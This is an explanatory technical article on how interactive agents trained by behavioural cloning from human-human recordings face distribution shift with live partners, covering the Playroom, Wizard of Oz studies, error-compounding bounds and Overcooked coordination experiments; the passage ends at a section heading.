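# Distribution shift between human-human demonstrations and live human-agent interaction

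## How agents are trained on recordings of people playing together

An interactive agent is a program that acts alongside a person in real time. It may move a character in a shared game, carry out typed requests, or answer questions about a scene that both can see. One way to build such an agent is to record two people doing the task together and train the program to behave like one of them. These recordings are called human-human demonstrations. After training, the agent takes that person's place and plays or works with another person, called the partner. This is live human-agent interaction, in which the partner and agent each react to what the other does.

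Live interaction differs from the recordings because the agent makes mistakes that the recorded person did not make, the partner reacts to those mistakes, and the partner may from the start treat a machine differently than a person. Machine-learning researchers call it distribution shift when a system encounters a different mix of cases in use than in training. For interactive agents, this shift includes changes in how the human partner behaves.

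### What a recording contains

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), for example, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group built the Playroom, a simulated 3D set of rooms with randomly arranged toys and furniture. Two people each controlled a virtual robot that could walk about and pick things up, and they typed messages to each other. One, the setter, gave an instruction or asked a question, and the other, the solver, carried it out or answered. Each round began with a prompt that only the setter saw, such as one telling them to ask the other player to bring one or more objects. The setter explored the room and typed an instruction that fitted both the prompt and the room. The pair had at most two minutes. The group let people play freely for a small part of the data, but used prompts for the rest to control how often particular words and skills came up.

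Suppose the setter's prompt is to have the other player position one thing relative to another, and the setter types "take the white robot and place it on the bed". A human solver looks around, sees a toy robot on the floor, walks over, grabs it, carries it to the bed and lets go. The setter watches and ends the round. In the real data, setters took an average of 26 seconds to pose a task, and solvers took an average of 28 seconds to complete it.

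The recording of such a round contains each player's observations (the images on their screen and the text they received), actions (mouse movements, key presses, grabs and the many moments of doing nothing) and typed language, which the group treated as another kind of action. The group then split the recordings by role, so that one training set contained what setters saw and did, and another contained what solvers saw and did. A single player's sequence of observations and actions is usually called a trajectory.

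The solver's trajectory includes the setter only as part of what the solver observes, such as a line of text that arrives at some moment or a second robot that crosses the picture. It records what she did in response to this solver, but not what she would have done if the solver had walked off with a different toy.

### From a recording to a policy

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing a player's next action from what the player has seen so far. In the Playroom, the policy is a neural network that takes in the images and text up to the present and outputs a probability for each possible next action.

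Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to get a policy out of recordings. It is ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded observations as the input and the recorded person's next action as the correct answer. Training lowers the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t})\right]$$

where $o_{\le t}$ is everything the player has observed up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the person took at that step, $\pi_\theta$ is the network with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the average runs over trajectories produced by people ($\pi^*$). If the network gives a probability of 0.8 to "grab" at the moment when the human solver grabbed the robot, that step adds 0.22 to the sum. If it gives 0.01, the step adds 4.6.

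This formula comes from the probability of a whole trajectory, which is a product with two factors per step: the probability that the policy picks the action, and the probability that the environment returns the next observation. The second factor does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out of training as a constant. In a two-player game, that factor includes the setter's behavior. If she types a second message or steps out of the way, that counts as part of the environment in the solver's data. Cloning a solver therefore requires no model of setters. This makes the method simple, but it also means that training does not account for how a setter would respond to a different solver.

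A cloned agent learns without acting. The group sees this as an advantage, because the agent does not have to explore by trial and error, and as a drawback, because it cannot learn from the results of its own actions.

A reinforcement learning agent learns from its own actions, receiving a numerical reward and shifting its policy towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In a two-player task it also needs a partner. Self-play uses a copy of the agent, which takes no human time, but the agent then practises only with partners that behave as it does. Reinforcement learning combines easily with behavioural cloning. The Playroom agents that did best were trained with cloning and a form of reinforcement learning, and the same network played both setter and solver.

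### Why developers start from recordings

The direct way to train an agent that people find useful would be to have an untrained agent interact with people and let them reward it when it does well. In a setting like the Playroom, the rewards have to come from human raters because no program can replace their judgment. A script can check whether a given toy is on the bed, but people ask for far more than that, often ambiguously, and what counts as success is partly a matter of opinion.

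Those raters would rarely see an untrained agent succeed. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that succeeds with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so a rater would have to watch about 1,000 trials to see one success. If each trial lasted 55 seconds, the average length of a recorded episode, this would take about 15 hours. The failures teach the agent very little, because they all receive the same rating. A pass-or-fail rating cannot carry more information about behaviour than its entropy, the amount of uncertainty it resolves. This is 1 bit per trial for an agent that succeeds half the time and about 0.011 bits for one that succeeds once in 1,000 trials.

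Raters could instead compare failures and mark which one came closer to success. According to the paper, this would give an agent that is just starting to learn some direction, but its improvements would likely be too small to see for a long time, and training would need many more ratings. This prediction is based on earlier work on reinforcement learning, not on measurements in the Playroom.

The deeper reason is a result known as the performance difference lemma. Write $V^{\pi^*}$ and $V^{\pi}$ for the average value that the human expert and the agent achieve, $\pi^*(s)$ for how often the expert is in situation $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the value the agent achieves if it takes action $a$ there. Then, in the form the paper gives,

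$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_{s} \pi^*(s) \sum_{a} \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The sum weights each situation by how often the expert gets into it, so the gap depends on how the agent would choose in situations that a competent person reaches, such as standing in front of the right toy with the gripper open. A beginner hardly ever stands there, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do there, and an agent that often stood there would already be fairly good at the task. The lemma also implies that the gap is zero if the agent chooses as the expert does in the expert's situations. Recordings consist of exactly these situations, paired with the expert's choices.

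*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes DeepMind's follow-up project, which cloned an agent from solver trajectories alone. It gives the same justification, arguing that using human rewards to train an agent that starts out acting at random would require interactions at an enormous scale and speed. It adds that raters are more inclined to keep interacting with an agent that shows at least rudimentary intelligence. Both projects treated the cloned policy as a first stage, to refine later with human feedback.

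However, a network trained on a finite set of recordings cannot match the expert exactly, and even a small mismatch can lead an episode into a situation that the recordings don't contain.

### The same instruction, given to an agent

In this example, a cloned agent takes the solver's place. The instruction about the white robot comes from an episode in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, but the failure described below is invented. In the actual episode, a trained agent found the robot and put it on the bed.

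The setter types the same words as before. For the first few seconds, the agent behaves as usual, turning and heading for some toys on the floor. Then it grips a white aeroplane next to the robot.

Solvers in the recordings occasionally ended up with the wrong object, though plainly wrong choices were rarer. Raters judged about 93% of the human instruction-following episodes successful, including some that look odd even though neither player made a mistake. In one, the setter asked for "the object next to the magenta table", presumably meaning a red aeroplane, and the solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table. The wording allowed either object, and the episode counted as a success.

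The setter types "no, the robot". Setters in the recordings sent about one message per episode, so the recordings contain few second messages that reject what the solver is doing. The agent has learned from many episodes that a solver with a toy in its gripper and "bed" in its instructions goes to the bed, so it goes there and drops the aeroplane. Now the aeroplane is on the bed, the robot is still on the floor, the agent has two messages to take into account, and the setter has gone to stand beside the robot to make her meaning clear. Very few recorded solvers can have faced a situation like this. The network still outputs a probability for every action, but it had almost no recorded choices from which to learn what those probabilities should be.

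Because the rooms vary at random, even a flawless agent meets scenes that no recording contains, and a well-trained network copes with much of this variation. Picking up the wrong toy is a bigger problem because the agent's own action produces the unfamiliar scene, and its next action, chosen with less guidance from the recordings, can produce a stranger one. A human solver would have looked at the aeroplane, put it down and fetched the robot. Cloning can teach this recovery only if the recorded solvers made and corrected mistakes often enough, and *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* accordingly lists corrective behaviour among the things that demonstrations should cover. But people's mistakes are a poor substitute for an agent's, because someone who can see the screen seldom mistakes an aeroplane for a robot.

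So far the setter has acted as she would have with a clumsy human. But she might have worded her first message differently if she had believed a machine would read it.

### The Wizard of Oz method

Researchers who built natural-language interfaces, programs that let people query a database or book a trip in ordinary sentences, worried about this decades earlier. Most dialogue researchers used conversation between people as their model, assuming that talk with a computer should resemble it as closely as possible. Jönsson and Dahlbäck (1988) argued against that assumption in *Talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend*, and Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg (1993) set out the full case in *Wizard of Oz Studies*. Speakers fit their language to the listener. Adults talk differently to children and to foreigners, and children seem able to adjust by the age of four. There is good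 reason to expect people to adjust to computers too. People often phrase requests indirectly out of politeness, but may see no need to be polite to a database. A designer who works from human conversations could spend effort on handling indirect requests that users rarely make.

Recording people with an existing program does not solve the problem, because users adapt to what that program can and cannot do, and the data then reflect the old system. Researchers got around this by having a hidden person, the wizard, read the participant's messages and write the replies while the participant believed she was typing to a computer. The psychologist J. F. Kelley recalls in his essay *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* that he coined the name around 1980 at Johns Hopkins University, where a real curtain hid him from the participants. Alphonse Chapanis's laboratory there had already run studies with an experimenter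 in the loop.

Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, used the method to build a calendar program. He first played the part of the whole system and wrote a simple language processor from the messages he collected. Fifteen people then used the program while he secretly stepped in whenever it failed, and he extended its dictionaries after each session. Six more people used it without his help, and it handled between 86% and 97% of their requests correctly, depending on the criterion. The test was small and covered one narrow subject, but the training data came from users who thought their partner was a machine.

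Early comparisons suggested that this belief mattered. Jönsson and Dahlbäck review an experiment by Guindon, Shuldberg and Conner in which 32 graduate students typed questions to what they thought was an automatic adviser on statistics software. Their sentences were more complete and formal than those in typed conversations between people, although the hidden adviser hardly ever rejected a fragment. Guindon and her colleagues attributed this to the students' prior beliefs. Jönsson and Dahlbäck note that the published account does not describe how formal the adviser's own replies were, so the students may simply have followed its style. *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems* (Fraser and Gilbert, 1991) compared 100 flight enquiries between people with 100 to a simulated computer. It found significant differences, and the simulated set was generally easier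 for a computer to analyse. Fraser and Gilbert had told callers nothing about the service. The callers concluded for themselves that it was a computer, so the effect of that belief is hard to separate from the effect of whatever led them to it.

People type slowly and misspell, which can give them away when they pose as a computer. To make the simulation convincing, Dahlbäck's group gave its wizards, the people playing the computer, menus with some 2,300 rows of ready-made text and ran 20 to 40 pilot sessions for some applications. In a later series of 60 dialogues, which included some with an openly human partner, only two participants voiced suspicions. The group defended the deception by arguing that the differences between how people address computers and humans lay in things like pronoun use, which people barely control and so cannot act out on request. Behaviour may also have changed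 in another way, since some participants in the transcripts seemed to drop their task midway and start testing what the system could do.

In their Wizard of Oz study, Dahlbäck and colleagues did not ask the wizards to imitate any particular limitation, partly because nobody could say what future systems would be unable to do. Their dialogues therefore show how people address a supposed machine that understands them well. A Wizard of Oz version of the Playroom would capture how a setter words her request to a robot she believes is automatic, but not how she responds to an agent's mistakes, because the hidden human solver would still pick up the right toy.

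## What changes when an agent replaces one of the two people

A setter who words her first message differently for a machine has changed her behaviour. If she types "no, the robot" after the agent grabs an aeroplane, she may be responding just as she would to a clumsy human solver, only more often. Writing out the probability of an episode separates these two changes.

### The probability of an episode

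Let $s_t$ be the state of the room at step $t$, $a_t$ the solver's action and $b_t$ the setter's action. Let $h_t$ be the history, meaning everything that has happened in the episode up to the moment when the players choose those actions. Write $\pi^*$ for the policy of the human solvers and $\sigma_{\text{rec}}$ for the policy of the setters in the recordings. The probability of a recorded episode $\tau$ is then

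$$P_{HH}(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)\;\sigma_{\text{rec}}(b_t \mid h_t)\;p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b_t).$$

The factor $p(s_0)$ covers the random arrangement of the room and the choice of prompt. The last factor covers the simulated physics, such as where a dropped toy lands. The product assumes that both players choose at the same moment, so neither sees the other's current action, and that each policy uses only the part of the history its player could see.

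Putting an agent in the solver's place replaces $\pi^*$ with the network $\pi_\theta$ and leaves the room and the physics alone. The setter's policy needs more care, because she brings things into the episode that the recording does not contain. Let $\beta$ stand for what she believes about her partner when the episode starts, and $m$ for what she remembers of earlier rounds. Her policy is then $\sigma(b_t \mid h_t, \beta, m)$. In the recordings, $\beta$ is the belief that the partner is a person, and $m$ contains rounds with people. In live interaction either can differ. Averaging over the beliefs and memories of the people who play with the agent gives a policy $\sigma_{\text{live}}$, and

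$$P_{HA}(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\;\sigma_{\text{live}}(b_t \mid h_t)\;p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b_t).$$

*Modeling and Optimization of Human-Machine Interaction Processes via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Zheng and de Veciana, 2019) uses almost the same factorisation for a person and a machine that take turns. It assumes that the person follows one stable rule, so a new machine changes the histories people face but not how they respond to them. Even under that assumption, the estimate of the human rule depends on which machine collected the data, because the data contain people's reactions only to what that machine did. Adding $\beta$ and $m$ removes the assumption that the rule is stable.

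### Dividing the divergence between agent and partner

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between an episode's probability in the recordings and its probability in live interaction, averaged over the recorded episodes. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The logarithm turns the products into sums. The starting state and the physics have the same factors on both sides, so they cancel. What remains, by the chain rule for KL divergence, is

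$$D(P_{HH}\,\|\,P_{HA}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim P_{HH}}\Big[\underbrace{D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)}_{\text{agent imitation}} + \underbrace{D\big(\sigma_{\text{rec}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\sigma_{\text{live}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)}_{\text{partner change}}\Big].$$

The agent-imitation term compares how the agent would act with how human solvers acted after the same history, and the partner-change term makes the same comparison for setters. Both terms average over the histories in the recordings.

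Behavioural cloning reduces only the agent-imitation term. The cloning loss equals that term plus the unpredictability of the human solvers, which training cannot reduce. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* counts the setter as part of the environment in its derivation, so the partner-change term becomes part of a constant that does not affect training, even when the term is large. The term may not actually be constant. If setters remember earlier rounds with this agent, then $\sigma_{\text{live}}$ depends on $\theta$ through those memories, and retraining the agent changes how people treat it.

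Developers cannot measure the partner-change term from human-human recordings alone. People might talk to machines exactly as they talk to each other, or they might give machines clipped commands. The human-human demonstrations could be identical in both cases, so any number a developer computes from them would be the same. But the partner-change term would be zero in the first case and could be large in the second. It would be infinite if setters sometimes said things to people that nobody would ever say to the agent, such as a joke about the solver's weekend.

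### State shift and response change

It is more practical to distinguish changes in the human partner's behaviour than changes in whole episodes. How often setters do something depends on how often each situation comes up and on what they do in it. In a state shift, situations come up more or less often than in the recordings, but setters would act the same way in each. In a response change, setters act differently in the same situation because their partner is an agent.

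In an invented example, human solvers fail 50 of 1,000 instructions and an agent fails 400. Setters shorten their next command 10% of the time after a human failure and 50% of the time after an agent failure. They never shorten it after a success.

| | Failures per 1,000 instructions | Share followed by a shortened command | Shortened commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solver | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Agent, setters respond as before | 400 | 10% | 40 |
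| Agent, setters respond differently | 400 | 50% | 200 |

Shortened commands rise from 5 to 200, a factor of 40. State shift accounts for a factor of 8, because failures are eight times as common, and response change accounts for a factor of 5. These factors are the same in either order, but the split of the 195 extra commands depends on which change comes first. If the failures change first, state shift adds 35 commands and response change adds 160. If the setters' responses change first, response change adds 20 and state shift adds 175.

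The example also shows how recorded histories can hide a response change. If the solver can only fail or succeed, and the setter can only choose whether to shorten the next command, the partner-change term is about 0.018, because the setters behave differently only after a failure and the recordings contain few failures. The agent-imitation term is about 0.33. Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over live histories, raises the partner-change term to about 0.20, roughly eleven times as much. A developer who looked only at situations common in human-human interaction would hardly notice a change that affects one in five instructions given to the agent.

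The split between state shift and response change also depends on how finely one describes a situation. Suppose some failures are baffling, such as carrying off an aeroplane when asked for a robot, and others are understandable, such as picking the wrong one of two white robots. Setters shorten their next command after 55% of baffling failures and 5% of understandable ones, whether the solver is a human or an agent. If 5 of the 50 human failures and 360 of the 400 agent failures are baffling, setters again shorten 5 commands after human failures and 200 after agent failures. The whole factor of 40 is now state shift, and the apparent response change came from counting the two kinds of failure as one.

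Logs of live use have the same problem. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) analyses WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. After the fifth turn, 83.15% of user messages are renewed attempts at the request with feedback on the previous answer. There is no human-human figure for the same requests to compare this with. Even if the rate were higher than between people, it would not show whether ChatGPT failed more often or users corrected it more readily. The paper also predicts that users will give more feedback if they know that the model will learn from it. That would be a belief effect, a change in how people respond that comes from what they believe about their partner, regardless of how the partner behaves.

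To separate the two changes, an experimenter has to hold the history fixed and vary the partner. For instance, a hidden person could reproduce the agent's mistakes while the experimenter tells some setters that their partner is a machine and others that it is a person. Experiments on beliefs about machines use versions of this design.

### The compounding of one imitator's errors

Imitation learning has an older problem that arises even without a partner. Supervised learning assumes that training and test cases come independently from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that an imitator violates this assumption because its own actions determine what it sees next. Mistakes can therefore compound, and Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the resulting loss in performance that grows with the square of the episode's length.

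In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the result concerns an episode of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the imitator's average rate of disagreement with the expert in situations the expert gets into, and $J$ the expected total cost of a policy. Then

$$J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

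The chance of at least one mistake is at most $T\epsilon$, and a mistake can spoil at most all $T$ steps, so the agent spoils at most $T^2\epsilon$ more steps than the expert on average. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that is up to 10 more steps in an episode of 100 steps and up to 40 more in one of 200. Some tasks reach this rate of growth, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

In many tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from. If a wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost when an expert takes over afterwards, the imitator's total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. This bound requires measuring $\epsilon$ in the situations the imitator itself reaches. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The imitator acts, an expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have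 taken, and training continues on the old and new data together. For the agent in the Playroom, a person would have to say what a solver should do once the aeroplane is on the bed.

Later theory is more favorable to plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that with the logarithmic loss, which the Playroom agents also used, the performance gap need only grow in proportion to episode length if the expert is deterministic, the class of policies contains the expert's, and one set of parameters serves all time steps. The proof uses the probability that expert and imitator disagree anywhere in an episode. Until they first disagree, they take the same actions and so meet the same situations, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total reward kept on the same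 scale, longer episodes did not make the imitator worse.

But human solvers aren't deterministic. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of recordings needed still grows with the square of the episode length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had shown that without additional assumptions no algorithm avoids quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors can grow exponentially with episode length when actions vary continuously, as steering or mouse movements do, and longer demonstrations do not help. So how badly a cloned agent's errors compound depends a lot on the task.

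### Why a partner who reacts strains the guarantee

These results all assume a fixed environment, in which the same action in the same situation gives the same probabilities for the next situation, whether the expert or the imitator acts. A toy on a simulated floor meets this condition, but a setter meets it only if she follows the same rule in the recordings and with the agent, and if the "situation" includes everything she responds to.

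The setter's memory of the current episode causes little difficulty, because the history can serve as the state. Her beliefs cause more. One could add $\beta$ to the state too, but the recordings contain only setters who thought they were dealing with a person, so they do not show what follows from any other belief. The proof by Foster and colleagues also shows where the problem starts. Even if an agent and a human solver had taken the same actions so far, their episodes could differ because the setter had typed something different at the beginning.

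Write $J_{\text{rec}}$ for expected cost with the recorded setters and $J_{\text{live}}$ for expected cost with setters who face the agent. Then

$$J_{\text{live}}(\pi_\theta) - J_{\text{rec}}(\pi^*) = \big[J_{\text{live}}(\pi_\theta) - J_{\text{live}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{\text{live}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{rec}}(\pi^*)\big].$$

The right-hand bracket is how much worse a human solver does when setters treat them as they treat the agent. A Wizard of Oz study can estimate the part of this difference that comes from setters believing their partner is a machine, since its hidden solver is a person. The difference may be negative, because people who word their requests more fully and formally for a machine may make a solver's work easier. The quadratic bound does not apply directly to the left-hand bracket, even though that bracket resembles the ordinary gap between imitator and expert. Developers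 measure $\epsilon$ on histories that the recorded setters helped to produce, and live setters can lead the agent into different histories.

An agent can do serious damage even if it copies the expert perfectly in every recorded situation. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator that learns to recommend actions to several players, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The paper constructs a game in which the learned mediator behaves exactly like the expert in every situation the expert reaches. When one player ignores the advice, the game enters a state that never occurs in the demonstrations. The expert would have given good advice there, but the learner may give bad advice at every remaining step. The difference between learner and expert in how much a player can gain by deviating then grows in proportion to the length of the game.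 Even infinitely many recordings would not help, because none would contain that state.

Tang and colleagues are concerned with players who deviate from the recorded behaviour for their own benefit, but the data lacks the same information when a partner deviates for other reasons. A setter might, for example, type "robot. bed." because she thinks machines prefer it. Two other theoretical papers also require broader data. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) finds that cloning in two-player games needs recordings of what happens when a player deviates, even if the learner already knows the rules of the environment. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) concludes that even an exact match guarantees little unless the demonstrations reach every state. These are worst-case results for learners that know nothing about unseen states. A trained network generalises from similar states, and may well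 interpret "robot. bed." correctly after training on longer sentences with the same words.

Experiments with chatbots give some idea of how much the partner matters. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, treat the user as the environment's transition function, since whatever the user types becomes the next state of the conversation. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user each copy practised with. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat.

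The two assistants scored almost the same against the role-playing simulator, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. Against the simulator trained on real messages, the assistant trained with role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. In a related comparison that gave the role-playing simulator real opening messages, the gap widened as conversations got longer, which Suh and colleagues liken to compounding error. They also had 283 people write texts with pairs of assistants. People preferred the assistant trained with role-play to the untrained original 50.6% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the original 58.1% of the time.

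These assistants learned from rewards rather than by cloning, so the experiment isolates the effect of the training partner. It shows that an agent can do very well with the partner it trained with and gain almost nothing with real people. The experiment doesn't establish whether a simulated user learned from recordings stays accurate. The people in the simulated user's training data were talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and they may respond differently to an assistant that behaves differently. Suh and colleagues name this as a limitation, since the assistant keeps changing during training while the simulated user stays the same.

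### Perfect imitators and partners who learn

If an agent chooses every action with the same probabilities as a human solver, and the setter thinks it is human, both terms of the KL divergence are zero for a single episode, so there is no distribution shift. Replacing a person with a machine matters only if it changes what the players do. But the match must also hold across episodes. A human solver may remember that "the usual place" meant the bed in the previous round. An agent that starts afresh each time will look odd to a setter who remembers it too, even if each episode matches human behavior on its own.

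Suppose the setter is now truthfully told that her partner is a machine, and nothing else changes. The agent-imitation term is still zero. If she words her first instruction differently, the partner-change term is positive, and the response change is purely a belief effect. It causes a state shift, because the solver now receives instructions that were rarer in the recordings. A real cloned agent might fail at these even though it performed flawlessly on recorded ones. The effect may not last, because the setter may stop believing what she was told, or stop caring, after she watches her partner hesitate, correct itself and put the robot neatly on the bed.

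A person who learns the agent's habits within one episode is harder to classify. Suppose the agent always takes the nearest object of the colour she names. After two mistakes she notices this, and she moves the white aeroplane out of the way before asking for the white robot. If "the situation" means only the current scene, this is a response change, because no recorded setter clears the floor before asking for a robot. If it means the whole history, the change may be a state shift, because she might have done the same with a human solver who had twice taken the nearest white thing, and such histories have now become common. The recordings probably can't show whether she would have, because human solvers hardly ever behave that way.

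Conditioning on more of the past therefore moves cases from response change to state shift. If the situation also included the setter's beliefs and all her earlier rounds, hardly any response change would be left, and the distinction would be useless. Conditioning on the history of the current episode, but not on $\beta$ and $m$, is a sensible compromise. The KL decomposition also requires this, because its terms add up to the whole divergence only if each conditions on everything earlier in the episode. Learning across rounds, which matters when people and agents play together repeatedly, then counts as response change. For example, if a setter spent yesterday with the agent and begins today's first round by moving the aeroplane, that is a response change, because nothing has happened yet today to explain it.

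## Overcooked agents trained on recorded players and tested with live ones

Overcooked is a video game in which players control chefs who cook and serve dishes together. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version to test whether an agent needs recordings of people to play well with people. They compared agents trained only with other agents to one trained with a model of recorded players, first in simulation and then with 60 live partners. Their game became one of the most popular tests of cooperation between people and agents, and much of the later work using it disputes what the recordings contributed.

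### The game and the cost of an unexpected move

Two players share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players the same 20 points. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

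Carroll and colleagues used five kitchens. Cramped Room is so tight that players easily collide. Coordination Ring is a loop, so players block each other unless they go round in the same direction. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player can do one job faster than their partner can. Forced Coordination separates the players so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, pairs do better if they pass onions across a central counter instead of carrying them round it.

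Self-play had already produced agents that could compete with experts in games such as Go and Dota without ever training with people. Carroll and colleagues thought this worked because those games are competitive. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a careful agent picks the action $a$ with the highest $\min_b u(a,b)$, where $u(a,b)$ is the agent's payoff when the other player chooses $b$. If the opponent then makes a mistake, the agent's payoff can only go up. In the paper's example, the agent picks a branch expecting 3 points, the human errs, and the agent gets 7.

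In a cooperative game, an agent that has practised with copies of itself picks the $a$ with the highest $\max_b u(a,b)$, because its partner has always played the best $b$. Unlike the agent's choice in the competitive game, this choice has no guaranteed minimum. In the paper's cooperative example, the agent picks a branch worth 8 points if the partner plays along, but the human does something else and both get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

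In the kitchen, this could happen when a soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. Suppose the human is better placed to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but the human heads for the plates. An agent whose policy relies on the best division of labour still goes for a plate, and nobody fetches the onion.

### Two models from one set of recordings

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They discarded pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left between 12 and 17 recordings per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They then split the recordings into two halves and cloned a separate model from each half to serve as a human proxy, which stands in for a person in training or testing. The agent practised with one model, the training proxy, and was paired with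 the other, the test proxy, in the simulated test.

Both proxies chose each action based on 64 hand-designed features of the current kitchen, such as the position of the nearest onion, and had no memory of earlier steps. They sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made them act randomly after three steps in the same place. When paired with themselves, most proxies scored about as well as an average human in the first three kitchens, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

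The human-trained agent learned by reinforcement learning with the training proxy as its partner. In most kitchens it had to start in self-play and gradually switch to the proxy, because agents that started with a competent proxy tended to let it earn all the points. Carroll and colleagues compared this agent with one trained in self-play and one from population-based training, in which three agents practised with each other and the procedure repeatedly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the strongest.

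The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the test proxy, they struggled to match even a plain cloned model, while the human-trained agent did much better. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the test proxy is an imperfect player. To measure how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test proxy. The self-play agents scored far below that agent, so the proxy's imperfect play doesn't explain the whole drop.

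This simulated test favoured the human-trained agent. The two proxies were trained on different recordings, but they had the same features, the same kind of network and the same rule for getting unstuck. Carroll and colleagues concede that the training proxy was probably more like the test proxy than like a real person.

### What the live partners changed

In the live test, Carroll and colleagues paired each of 60 participants with one type of agent for all five kitchens. A game lasted 400 steps, or about a minute according to *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), which reports a similar, later comparison. The human-trained agent scored higher than both the self-play agent and the population-trained agent in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of the two in the others. Agent type had a significant effect on score (F(2,224) = 6.49,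 p < .01), and the human-trained agent's advantage was significant over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01). In some kitchens, a person playing with the human-trained agent outscored two people playing together, although the human pairs were playing longer games and had no reason to hurry towards step 400.

The human-trained agent's advantage was smaller with live partners than with the test proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that live partners learned to work around the other agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried a finished soup to the counter by stepping right and then down, even when a person stood in the top right corner and the path down and then right was free. People learned to keep out of the corner. In Coordination Ring, the same agents usually handled traffic in only one direction for a given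 part of the job, and they kept colliding with people coming the other way until the person gave way. The human-trained agent took the shortest route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but when carrying onions it tended to follow the person's choice of direction.

The proxy could not learn any of this. It would walk into the same corner at step 390 as at step 10 if the kitchen looked the same, so collisions that a person would soon have avoided kept lowering the self-play agent's score in simulation. That would explain why the gap shrank, but Carroll and colleagues offer these observations as speculation, and the paper does not report whether scores with the self-play agent rose during a game. The two tests also used different agents, because the researchers improved their training settings after the live study and reran only the simulations. This may account for some of the difference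 in effect size.

The fixed proxy also limited what the human-trained agent could learn. An agent in Coordination Ring might benefit from holding its course for a few seconds if people then switch direction for the rest of the game. A proxy without memory never switches permanently, so training doesn't reward the agent for holding its course. To learn to use human adaptation, an agent needs live partners or a partner model that adapts.

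In many of the live games, people who had been told that their partner was an AI hardly tried to cook, which the researchers had not planned for. They watched the agent or stood in its way, apparently to see where it would break, much as some of Dahlbäck's participants dropped their task to test the supposed computer. Carroll and colleagues removed these games and the broken recordings, 41 of the 300 games that 60 people would play in five kitchens. With the uncooperative games put back, the human-trained agent still beat the population-trained one (p < .01), but its advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06). The paper reports the overall effect for this analysis as F(2,250) = 4.10 with p < .01, but that F value gives a p of about .018.

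Removing the uncooperative games makes sense for measuring how well an agent cooks with people who want to cook, but those games should stay in the data for predicting how the agent would do with the people who actually play with it.

### How well the proxies predicted live players

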